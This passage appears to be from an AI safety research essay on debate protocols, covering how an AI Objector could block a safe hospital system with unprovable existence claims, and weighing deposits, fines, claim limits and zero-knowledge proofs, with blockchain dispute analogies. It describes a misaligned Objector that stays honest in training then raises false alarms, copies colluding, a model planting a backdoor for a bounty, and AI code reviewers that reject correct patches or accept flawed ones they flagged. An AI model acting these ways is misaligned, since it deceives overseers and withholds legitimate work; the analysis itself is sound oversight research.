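Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the UK AISI safety case sketch, asked whether the new result should reassure people, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen completeness as the problem, because a judge can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

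Barnes hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know with the primality test, because they understand mathematics well enough to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but not with the search for factors. With such a protocol, an Objector's claim "I know there is a flaw, but not where" would carry little weight if the Objector should be able to search the argument.

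### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring one debater to write out its full argument. In the version with cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the other debater then names the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The Proponent would write down a test result for each of the 1,024 messages on the list. To dispute the claim of absence, an Objector would have to name one wrong result, and the judge would repeat that test. The rules don't allow the Objector to say only that one of the results is wrong. If one is wrong, an honest Objector can find it by repeating all 1,024 tests, because the argument is never too long for an honest debater to check.

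This rules out false alarms about short lists but can't help with a 128-bit trigger. For a large computer program, the developer would need documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

The rules require asking more people when the judge's answers are uncertain. Suppose people disagree about whether a reply identifies a patient. The Proponent states what share of people would say yes. If the Objector disputes that figure, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with it. The number of people needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much the conclusion changes when people's answers change slightly.

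For a claim that none of *N* replies identifies a patient, *K* is about *N*. If the chance of a "yes" rises by a small amount *δ* for every reply, the chance of at least one "yes" rises by about *Nδ*. The number of judgements therefore grows with *N*², as did the work required by the estimator. With the constants in the written protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers even when *K* = 1, although the machine-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

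Irving has also discussed a more idealised protocol, in which each debater commits to a table of unlimited size and uses pointers to show the judge particular entries. He noted that a malicious prover in this protocol can't force an honest one to do significantly more work than an honest debate would require, which would remove much of the Objector's power to waste the Proponent's time. But even against an honest Objector, an honest Proponent who defends an absence claim by listing every case would need a row for every possible input, and no real computer could store that table.

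### When all the evidence shares a blind spot

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable. It replaced each judgement with a majority vote over many pieces of supporting evidence. By Theorem 8.3, this gives *ρ* = ½, a level at which errors shrink as the argument moves up from the details to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that a judge can't establish that the evidence is independent just by asking more questions of the same kind.

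A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, shows why it matters whether errors are independent. Suppose the Proponent offers five test suites, each of which wrongly approves a system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are wrong together only about 0.9% of the time. But if the suites share a blind spot, such as leaving out medical abbreviations, all five may be wrong together 10% of the time. Checking each suite alone would still show a 10% error rate, and adding a hundred more with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

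Even a weak correlation between errors limits how much extra evidence helps. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, the average of any number of votes is no more precise than the average of 100 independent ones. With a 10% error rate, the worst-case chance that the majority is wrong then stays near 0.6%, no matter how many votes are added.

The objection weakens the corrected theorem less than it weakens the 2025 version. As the example with three tests showed, the corrected definition already lets the estimator's doubts coincide. When all the evidence agrees, a majority vote has a *ρ* between 1 and 2, however many votes there are. No conclusion that depends on its subclaims can have a *ρ* below 1, because the estimator can always shift its doubt onto one set of subclaims that reverses the conclusion. The old target of ½ therefore cannot be met even with perfectly independent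 evidence.

More evidence can make an absence claim less stable by this measure. If the Proponent backs each of four "no leak" claims with a majority vote over three tests, *ρ* rises from 4 to 6, because each majority vote contributes 1.5 instead of 1.

But the correction deals only with errors in the estimator's probabilities and doesn't make the evidence reliable. If all five test suites omit medical abbreviations, it can be true that none of them found a leak, and the debate can follow that evidence correctly to the wrong conclusion. The forum post points out that this is especially likely when one model, or a family of similar models, produces all the evidence.

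The post suggests estimating the correlation from earlier debates with the same prover and trusting a majority vote only if the worst-case risk is low enough. A patient adversary could build a good record and then exploit it. The overseer also needs many past cases whose correct answers eventually became known, and such cases may be hard to find for rare dangers.

An Objector can use the same uncertainty against a safe system. "Your test suites share a blind spot" is another bare existence claim, and the Proponent can't refute it by running the same suites again. The debaters need further evidence to settle whether the existing evidence is independent, and the Objector can claim that the further evidence has a blind spot too.

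## Can false alarms be made too expensive to raise?

In prover-estimator debate, an Objector that spreads its suspicion over 1,024 harmless messages loses only 1/1,024 of a point when the judge tests one. That is a very small penalty for keeping the hospital's system switched off. The hospital could increase the penalty by fining the Objector when someone refutes its claim, or by taking a deposit that the Objector gets back only if it proves the claim.

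### Paying to continue a debate

Barnes and Christiano propose a score deduction of this kind to deal with looping debates. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next topic. If both will, one is picked at random to do so.

A debater with a good argument should be willing to give up points to continue, because a few more rounds will lead to something the judge can check. Continuing a circular argument wastes points because it never leads to anything checkable. A reader asked what the judge should do if the debaters disagree and neither gives up points to continue. Barnes answered that the judge should ignore claims that have only circular support. She thought the same rule would handle arguments that branch forever. Under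 this rule, such an argument loses to a finite one and draws with an unsupported answer.

When the Objector makes an unproven existence claim and there are too many messages to test, neither side can reach anything the judge can check, so the debate ends in a draw. The payments make this worse for the Proponent, who has to pay for the chance to reply because an Objector with nothing to add is willing to stop.

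If the system stays off after a draw, the Objector has what it wanted. Barnes's rule helps only if the hospital then ignores the claim and decides from the test results. Bare existence claims would then achieve nothing, but the hospital would also ignore every true warning that the Objector can't support.

### Scoring probabilities

Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earn points when they are uncertain. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever put more probability on the right answer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best average score for stating the probability it believes. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one if the claim is true but 5.3 less if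 it is false, so on average it scores about 0.09 less.

A scoring rule needs someone to find out the answer eventually, and with a bare existence claim this may be possible only if the claim is true. A tester who finds a leaking message proves the claim, but if nobody finds one, the question stays open and there is nothing to score. An Objector that is scored only when a leak turns up does best by saying "100%" every time.

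The hospital could score a different claim, such as "testers will find a leaking message within 200 hours". Everyone will know the answer by then, so an Objector that exaggerates loses points. But an honest Objector that is certain the system has a 128-bit trigger would have to give this claim a probability near zero, because the testers almost certainly won't find the trigger. The hospital would learn how easy the danger is to find, which can be very different from how likely it is to exist.

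### When a fine is enough

Let *G* be the number of points a block is worth to the Objector, *F* the fine for a claim that someone proves false, and *e* the chance that someone does. Suppose also that refuting the claim ends the block, so the Objector gets *G* only if nobody refutes it. A false claim is then worth, on average,

(1 − *e*)*G* − *eF*

The expected payoff from a false claim is positive when the chance of exposure, *e*, is below *G*/(*G* + *F*). If a block is worth *G* = 10 points and the fine is *F* = 100, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

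The hospital therefore doesn't have to investigate every claim. If a full investigation takes 200 hours and always settles the question, the hospital can investigate a random 10% of claims, which takes an average of 20 hours per claim. An Objector that makes false claims loses points.

The share of claims that the hospital investigates also determines how confident an honest Objector must be before it speaks. Honest Objectors can be mistaken, so let *p* be the probability that the Objector gives its own claim. It risks the fine only if the claim is false, so it gains by speaking when

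*p* > 1 − *G*/(*e*(*G* + *F*))

With the same figures, an Objector needs to be only 9% confident to object if the hospital investigates a tenth of claims, but 55% confident if it investigates a fifth and 91% confident if it investigates all of them. Investigating fewer claims therefore discourages fewer uncertain warnings, but it leaves many blocks in place on weak grounds.

Fines can't deter a false claim that nobody can refute. If the chance of exposure is one in a million, the fine has to be about 10 million points to deter an Objector that gains 10. Very large fines also deter honest Objectors, because investigators make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one true claim in a thousand, a fine of 10 million means an honest Objector loses 10,000 points per claim on average, for a gain of 10.

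### Deposits and the warnings they silence

A large enough deposit deters false claims, even ones that are impossible to refute. The Objector puts down *S* points and loses them unless it proves its claim by a deadline. If it gains *G* points from the block in the meantime, a false claim earns it *G* − *S* overall, which is a loss whenever *S* is larger than *G*.

An honest Objector may fail to find proof in time. If its chance of success is *π* and it gains just as much from the block, its claim is worth

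*G* − (1 − *π*)*S*

It therefore stays silent when *π* is below 1 − *G*/*S*. With *G* = 10 and *S* = 12, it speaks only if its chance of finding proof is at least one in six. A deposit of 20 raises this minimum to one in two, and a deposit of 100 raises it to nine in ten.

The best deposit is thus only slightly larger than the dishonest Objector's gain, but the hospital doesn't know what that gain is. If the hospital sets the deposit at 31 because it fears the gain could be as high as 30, an honest Objector that gains 10 needs a 68% chance of finding proof. Honest Objectors may also gain less than dishonest ones, because most of the benefit of a true warning goes to the patients. An Objector that gains only 5 needs a 58% chance even when the deposit is 12.

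The hospital could encourage honest Objectors by adding a reward *B* for proven claims. The chance of proof they need then falls to (*S* − *G*)/(*S* + *B*). With a deposit of 12 and a reward of 28, this is 2/40, or 5%. An Objector still loses by making a false claim, because nobody can prove it. But a large reward gives an Objector a reason to create the dangers it reports. For example, a model that helps prepare training data could plant a backdoor and collect the reward for finding it.

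### Limiting the number of claims

Instead of charging for claims, the hospital could allow only two unproven claims about each system. An Objector with ten invented dangers could then create 400 hours of work for the Proponent's side instead of 2,000. Proven claims shouldn't count towards the limit, so an Objector with ten real dangers and ten witnesses could still report them all.

The limit has to carry over from one debate to the next and cover every copy of the Objector, or a rerun would reset it. The hospital also has to recognise an old claim in new words, and cross-examination can help with this. A limit also makes vague claims more attractive. "Some message causes some kind of harm" covers every danger anyone could think of but uses up only one of the two claims, and it is enough to keep the system off if nobody can refute it.

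A milder option is to raise the deposit with each unproven claim. If it starts at 12 points and rises by 12 each time, ten claims require 660 points instead of 120. An honest Objector with one warning still deposits only 12.

### Refunds for proof without a witness

Under a strict rule, an Objector that proves a danger exists but can't locate it would lose its deposit. This would be unfair in the RSA-2048 example, where the primality test is a complete proof, so the Objector should get its whole deposit back.

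Deciding what to refund for a proof that establishes less than the Objector claimed is harder. Suppose the hospital returns a share *r* of the deposit. An Objector that expects only this partial refund gains by speaking when *G* is more than (1 − *r*)*S*. With *G* = 10 and *S* = 12, it gains if the refund is more than a sixth of the deposit. But a dishonest Objector that can offer the same kind of proof against a safe system gains too. For example, if the counting proof about 64-bit summaries earned such a refund, an Objector could profitably attack every filter that uses those summaries.

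The refund should therefore depend on how likely the danger is, given the proof. The counting proof alone should earn no refund. An Objector that points out the hash-function code, which has a 63% chance of having a trigger, could get back 63% of its deposit, or about 7.6 of 12 points. It would still make a net gain. Most evidence doesn't come with a clear probability, so the judge would have to estimate one, and the debaters would argue about it.

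The hospital could also keep the deposit for several years and return it if anyone finds the danger. The Objector would then need only a good chance that somebody will eventually find proof, even if it can't itself. This would help most with dangers that are hard to find now but better tools may uncover later.

### An Objector with other aims or a large budget

An Objector that wants the block for its own sake might give up 1,000 points to keep a monitoring tool switched off, so the deposit would have to be more than 1,000 points to deter it. An ordinary honest Objector that stands to gain 10 points would then stay silent unless it had at least a 99% chance of finding proof.

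Saved points cause a similar problem. Suppose an Objector has earned 1,200 points through honest work and may spend them as it likes. It can make a hundred false claims if the deposit is fixed at 12 points, or thirteen if the deposit starts at 12 and rises by 12 each time. An Objector that wants to block only one system may need only one false claim.

Penalties also work mainly during training, when losing points changes the model's behavior. Afterward, they have no effect unless developers train the model again or it has learned to pursue points. Developers therefore have to instill lasting habits through practice debates in which they know the right answers. But a misaligned Objector could be honest throughout training and later raise a false alarm to stop a system that conflicts with its goals.

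### Deposits with real money

Some blockchain systems use deposits to deter false disputes over large sums of money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger, and computation on it is expensive because many computers maintain it together. So an optimistic rollup carries out transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum, which accepts them unless someone disputes them in time. A false dispute can delay withdrawals for everyone who uses the rollup, much as a false alarm delays the hospital's system.

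*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson et al., 2024) describes how attackers could exploit this in Arbitrum, a rollup system. Under Arbitrum's original rules, each participant could be in only one dispute at a time. A group of *N* attackers could delay the outcome by about 2*N* challenge periods by disputing one another's claims and losing as slowly as possible before any of them faced an honest opponent. With week-long periods, ten attackers could cause a delay of about twenty weeks. For this reason, Arbitrum let only an approved group take part.

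Their replacement, BoLD, went live on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, on 12 February 2025, according to Arbitrum. Each claim in BoLD covers the whole history of a computation, so all honest participants defend the same claim, and one can take over if another stops. They can also answer every false claim at the same time. The dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attackers make. Arbitrum says a result normally becomes final after seven days, and a last-minute dispute can extend this to at most fourteen.

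BoLD's speed means more work for the honest side. A rival system, Cartesi, makes the claims compete in a knockout tournament. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that with eight false claims, Cartesi could take at least five weeks, compared with two for BoLD. But the honest side's work in BoLD grows in proportion to the number of false claims, while in Cartesi it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

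Anyone who posts a result on Arbitrum One must deposit 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. Arbitrum based its recommended deposit on what a delay would cost users. In October 2024, the network held about $3.4 billion of their assets. If users could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million, so Arbitrum recommended a deposit of more than $3.7 million. At the exchange rate it used, 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million.

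The hospital could also base its deposit on the cost of the delay, which is easier to estimate than the Objector's gain. An attacker that values a delay at more than $9.2 million may still raise a false alarm, but it will lose more than the delay costs everyone else.

Further deposits prevent attackers from exhausting the honest side's money. A BoLD dispute narrows a disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum can check. This happens at three levels of detail, and participants deposit another 555 ETH at the second level and 79 ETH at the third. Each level's deposit is about 6.5 to 7 times the next level's, because attackers who make many false claims at one level can force the honest side to make just as many deposits at the next.

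With these amounts, Arbitrum calculates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the honest side needs for its defence, even when Ethereum's fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a deposit of about a million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion, just to open a dispute. The hospital starts with a 200-to-1 disadvantage, so to reach Arbitrum's ratio it would have to charge the equivalent of about 1,291 hours of work for each claim.

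Alvarez and colleagues also suggest making each rival claim cost more than the last. If the first costs *S*, the second 2*S* and so on, ten false claims cost the attackers 55*S*. The honest side pays at most 11*S*, even if its claim comes last, and gets the money back. The attackers' disadvantage grows with every claim they add, but it grows much more slowly when a dispute has several levels. Alvarez and colleagues don't consider the scheme practical for the three levels that Arbitrum uses.

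### Why honest challengers can afford the deposit

A high deposit prevents few true objections on Arbitrum One because an honest participant can be sure of getting it back. The computation always gives the same result, so anyone can repeat it before putting down money. In the earlier formula, *π* is 1, which exceeds 1 − *G*/*S* for a deposit of any size. Participants who can't afford the deposit alone can pool their money. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says they have about 6.4 days to do so after they see a false result.

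A challenger must also post a rival result, rather than just claim that the existing one contains an error somewhere. The dispute then leads to the exact step where the two results differ. In this respect BoLD is much like the halving game, except that an honest challenger always knows which half to choose.

Refuting a false result is also cheap compared with the deposit. *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimates that, in a version of BoLD with one level, following one false claim down to a single step costs about 1.3 ETH in Ethereum fees. Arbitrum found that the most demanding part of the computation took about 2.5 hours on a rented computer and cost $2.50. An Objector that suspects a hidden trigger in the hospital's system has no comparable computation to run.

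Even on Arbitrum, deposits don't protect against every attacker. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal about $10 billion in assets by getting a false result accepted. A deposit of $9.2 million would hardly deter someone who expected to succeed. The honest side can prevent the theft by proving the result false, which takes at most about 60 moves. A rich attacker would therefore try to keep those moves off Ethereum, for instance by paying the people who choose which transactions to include.

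Less can safely be at stake in a dispute that depends on people's judgement than in one about a computation that anyone can repeat. *Accord* (2026) describes a system in which jurors put down deposits and decide questions such as whether a freelance developer delivered the agreed work. An attacker can win by controlling most of the deposits or by bribing jurors, so users should bring only disputes worth less than the cost of the cheaper attack. Whether a reply reveals a patient's identity is closer to this kind of question than to a repeatable computation.

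### Who should receive the money

If a dishonest Objector's whole deposit went to the side that proved it wrong, someone who paid for both sides of a dispute would get the money back and delay everyone else almost for free. To keep attackers from profiting by placing the honest deposits themselves, Arbitrum returns defenders' deposits but gives them only 1% of what attackers lose. Most of the rest goes to a common treasury.

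AI debate is especially exposed to this problem because the two debaters are often copies of one model. If both copies have the goal of keeping the system off, the Objector can raise a false alarm, and in a zero-sum game the penalty only moves points from one copy to the other. To make the two copies lose points overall, the developers have to destroy most of the points taken from the Objector instead of giving them to the other copy, but then the game is no longer zero-sum.

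Arbitrum doesn't use open disputes everywhere. It recommended that its smaller network, Nova, keep its list of approved participants. Nova held about $46 million when Arbitrum One held about $17 billion, so a deposit of $9.2 million would have been a fifth of Nova's total, and a smaller one would have made delays too cheap. A hospital whose system is worth less than an effective deposit could likewise let only Objectors with a good record delay the system's use.

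## What if the witness is too dangerous or secret to show?

The hospital's Objector may have a harmful message but refuse to show it because it might also work on systems that other hospitals already use, and anyone who read the debate could copy it. The message might also contain a real patient's details. Under the witness rule, an Objector that keeps its message secret loses, just like one that has no message. But if the judge makes an exception for dangerous secrets, an Objector with no message can claim to have one that is too dangerous to show.

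The Objector can often show the message only to the judge, who tests it and leaves it out of the transcript. This doesn't work if the judge is a crowd of paid reviewers, or if the witness is something the judge shouldn't see either, such as a recipe for a poison. In those cases, the Objector has to prove that it has a witness without revealing it.

### Proving a claim and revealing nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind judge suspects that a red ball and a green ball are identical. The judge hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always say whether the judge swapped the balls. If the balls were identical, anyone would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is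 about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the judge is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

Such proofs also exist for computer programs. The security company Trail of Bits describes one in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). A user runs a program that adds two secret numbers, 2 and 3, and gets a proof that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Each of the program's simple instructions fully determines the machine's next state, so mathematical relationships can describe the whole run, though proving every step takes a lot of computation.

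In the hospital's case, the developer could give a test copy of the system fake patient records with distinctive numbers. A checking program would run the system on a secret message and output "leak" if the reply contained one of those numbers. The Objector could then prove that it has a message that produces "leak". Chiesa and colleagues list earlier work on zero-knowledge proofs that a neural network produced a given output, including for large language models.

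This works only if an ordinary program can carry out the whole check, with the system's weights and the definition of harm fixed in advance. Even then, the hospital knows to keep the system off, but the developer can't see the message and so doesn't know what to repair. A secret better plan is even less useful, because a hospital that knows a better timetable exists but can't see it still has to use the old one.

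### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many cryptocurrencies. The group had designed quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for a critical part of an attack. It concluded that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the proof let outsiders verify the computing resources the attack would need without seeing sensitive details.

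Google's checking program ran a hidden circuit on 9,024 random inputs, compared the results with the right answers and counted the resources used. One circuit needed at most 1,175 qubits, a quantum computer's units of memory, and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, operations that are hard to carry out on quantum hardware. By the 3/*p* rule, 9,024 correct results give 95% confidence that the circuit fails on fewer than about one input in 3,000.

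Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof that passed the same check with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. It did this by exploiting bugs in the checking program. The program didn't check that the code for each operation was valid, and certain invalid codes made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. Another bug let the circuit erase qubits in a way that broke the rules for quantum circuits. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google has since fixed the program, and the forgery doesn't affect Google's scientific claims.

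Readers could have spotted the invalid codes in Trail of Bits' circuit if they had seen it, but the proof hid the circuit and so hid the cheating. An Objector could likewise look for a message that exploits a bug in the hospital's checking program, and the judge couldn't distinguish it from one that really makes the system leak. The Proponent should therefore get to inspect the program before the Objector uses it, since a bug could make the Proponent lose the debate.

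A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show that the secrecy is justified, either. The engineer who forged the proof wrote that he couldn't judge whether Google was right to hide its circuit, because he didn't know the details. The secrecy didn't last long anyway. By early June, other researchers had worked out equivalent circuits and improved on them, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

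### When the check needs a person or an experiment

A program can look for a planted record number, but someone has to judge whether a reply would let a reader identify a patient, because a program can't reliably decide that. Chiesa and colleagues prove that when a check depends on outside judgement or an experiment, no protocol can hide the witness in every case.

In one of their examples, an AI system finds an employee fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether the finding is right but shouldn't see the employee's medical records, and only a physician can say whether the records support it. In another, a company has a new drug molecule that a possible partner wants to test in a laboratory, but anyone with a sample can analyse it and learn the secret structure.

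The theorem allows the judge to spend far more time than the check takes. It also rules out a weaker kind of secrecy than zero knowledge, in which the judge may learn parts of the witness but not enough to recover a complete one.

The proof uses the table of random bits in which the witness is the label of an all-zero row. Suppose some protocol could prove that such a row exists without revealing which one.

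1. Take a table with no all-zero row, so that the claim is false. A cheater picks a row at random and follows the honest prover's instructions, but pretends that every entry in that row is zero.
2. Now take a second table that is identical except that the chosen row really is all zeros. Here the claim is true, and an honest prover using the same random choices would send exactly the same messages as the cheater.
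3. The judge has to reject the claim about the first table and accept the claim about the second. Since the messages are the same, the judge can tell the tables apart only by looking at the chosen row.
4. To look at that row, the judge must know its label, which is the witness.

If the judge decides correctly 99% of the time in each case, it must look at the chosen row at least 98% of the time. Anyone with a record of the rows it looked at can then find the witness by testing each one.

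The theorem shows that no single method works for all checks by a person, and its proof relies on the table's randomness. It doesn't mean that every such check reveals the witness. But the drug example has the same difficulty in practice, because the partner can't verify even one test result without submitting the molecule. Checking only a small sample of the results therefore doesn't protect the secret.

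Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters have the witness, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the Objector has it, the Proponent and the judge still have to use the Objector's messages and their own tests to tell whether the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues treat the Proponent and the judge as a single judge, so the same proof applies, as long as an honest Proponent needs only a realistic amount of computing power. An Objector that says "I can't prove this without showing you the input" may therefore be telling the truth.

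### Signed answers and a sealed laboratory

The judge has to look at the secret row because it has no other way to know that an answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues propose signed answers for checking long lists of test results, and these solve this problem too. Suppose a laboratory's staff run messages through the hospital's system and decide whether the replies identify a patient. The laboratory then signs each message together with the verdict.

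Giving the judge this signed record would reveal the message, so the Objector instead proves in zero knowledge that it has a message with a valid signature on the verdict "identifies a patient". An ordinary program can check a signature, so nobody has to judge the reply again. Apart from the signatures, the method needs only a standard kind of hash function, one for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

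The laboratory sees every message, so the Objector has to trust it to keep them secret. The judge has to trust it to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key. If the answers come from a database or a model rather than from people, trusted hardware can do the signing.

The hospital doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof when one laboratory can check the whole claim. The laboratory can sign a statement that the Objector's message made this version of the system identify a patient. The proof is useful when several parties each sign off on part of the claim. Suppose the laboratory certifies that the reply identifies a patient, and a panel of nurses certifies that a patient might plausibly send the message. A dishonest Objector could get the first signature for a bizarre message and the second for a harmless one. A zero-knowledge proof can show that both signatures are for the same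 message.

The hospital should choose the laboratory before the debate, with the agreement of both sides. The laboratory should test the system on isolated computers and name the exact version in its statement, so that an old result can't block a repaired system. It should also give the message in confidence to the engineers who have to repair the system.

If the Objector won't show its message even to the laboratory, the judge can treat the claim as a bare existence claim, since the judge can't tell an Objector that trusts nobody with its witness from one that has no witness. Some honest Objectors will lose this way because they fear the laboratory will leak the message.

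The secrecy can also have an end date. Trail of Bits notes that good practice in computer security is to wait 30 days after a fix is available before publishing the full details. At the start of the debate, the Objector could publish a hash of its message with random characters added, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess. After the fix, it would reveal the message and the added characters. If they match the hash, everyone knows that the Objector had the message from the start, and testers can try it on the old version. An Objector that made up its claim would have no working message to reveal and would lose its deposit.

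### A warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a warning without a public witness. They said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies didn't say which kinds of encryption were affected.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The agencies played a role like the sealed laboratory's, but the public doesn't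 know what they tested.

The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency asked them to list the encryption methods they depend on. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that it also asked them to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't fix immediately. Britain kept its existing timetable, which ends in 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

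The agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and they didn't tell the public to stop using encryption. They already wanted these upgrades because of quantum computers, so the work will be useful even if the discovery proves less serious than it sounds. The hospital gets no similar benefit from keeping a safe system switched off.

Outsiders had to guess what was at risk. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Gongora's *Digital security* reports his remarks and says the rumours that AI can break existing encryption with conventional computers are unconfirmed. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked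 modern encryption but still advise businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

Another discovery from the same week was much easier to assess because its details were public. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, after sharing it with the US government and outside cryptographers. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, one of those cryptographers, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, explains that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for the secret discovery.

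Sometimes the result of an attack can serve as a witness without revealing the method. If a company has a practical way to factor large numbers, an outsider could multiply two new secret primes and ask the company to factor the product. A correct answer would prove that the method works without showing how. It would also reveal that RSA is vulnerable, which officials might want to keep secret. This test isn't possible for an attack that nobody can carry out yet, but a proof like Google's can still establish what resources the attack would need.

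The hospital could use the same idea. The judge plants a fake record containing a random 64-bit number in a test copy of the system and lets the Objector send that copy messages that nobody else, including the judge, can read. If the Objector reports the correct number and had no other access to the record, it almost certainly made the system leak. The judge doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

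## How often do AI critics report flaws that are not there?

How strict the hospital's rules need to be depends partly on how often AI critics raise false alarms. The evidence below comes from critics whose users wanted them to find real problems, and from AI agents that had to respond to accusations they couldn't check. None of it tests an Objector that is trying to keep a system switched off. Such an Objector would have a reason to raise more false alarms than an ordinary critic does.

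### Inventing flaws and failing to describe them

OpenAI found false alarms when it trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then ranked critiques of it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. A developer who wants a critic to miss fewer bugs may therefore have to accept more invented ones.

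Two years earlier, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) studied whether a model can detect a flaw that it can't describe. The study compared two ways of choosing the best of several answers. The model either scored each answer directly or wrote critiques, in which case the answer with the least severe critique won. If direct scoring picks better answers, the model can probably detect flaws that it doesn't describe. The measurements suggested that even large models do this to some extent, although critiques did better on a few simple tasks such as addition. An Objector that detects a flaw it can't describe may be right to object, but it would lose under the witness rule.

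### Reviewers that can run the code

The most detailed recent figures come from code review, where a model decides whether to accept a patch (a proposed change to a program). In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written the patches, which all passed the usual tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch three times, at low, medium and high effort, and could run the code and write its own tests.

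Opus, the strongest model, rejected two of the 35 correct patches (6%) at every effort level. Sonnet rejected two or three. Haiku, the cheapest, rejected two at low effort, seven (20%) at medium and four at high. Because the sample is small, Opus's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

There were 27 of these false alarms in 315 reviews of correct patches. Only one described a defect that doesn't occur, though two others were impossible to verify. In 18, the reviewer had found a real defect that Django's official fix also has, and in five it had found a real defect that the patch wasn't supposed to repair. The remaining one described a real defect that the patch should have repaired. AI models did this sorting, and no person checked it.

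In 216 of the 232 rejections, the reviewers gave an input and its output, or a command they had run and its result. This may be why they reported so few nonexistent flaws, but Shen and colleagues didn't test reviewers that couldn't run code. Other studies report more basic mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models wrongly rejected correct functions, and 19% of these mistakes came from misreading a statement in the code. Some models also complained about code they couldn't see, such as parts of the standard Java library.

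The Claude reviewers missed real problems much more often than they raised false alarms. Depending on the model and effort level, they accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches. In 111 of the 290 acceptances, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but still accepted it. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests may check for more than the task required.

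Even so, a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the time when it objects. At medium effort, Opus caught 29 of the 55 wrong patches. Suppose it reviews 1,000 patches, of which 50 are wrong, the same 5% that the hospital assumed for hidden leaks. At the rates in the study, it would reject about 26 wrong patches and 54 correct ones, so about two in three rejections would be false alarms. The reviewer would still be useful if a person checked the 80 rejections, but not if its rejections kept good patches out for months.

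About 16.7% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that rate, someone who accepted every patch would be right 83.3% of the time, or 90.9% of the time if they accepted only those that Opus approved at medium effort.

### Accusations that nobody can check on the spot

Code reviewers can often check a claimed flaw by running the program, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that couldn't check. In each of 365 tasks, an agent had correct work and records that supported it, and then a message or file falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The facts needed to settle the matter were in outside systems the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

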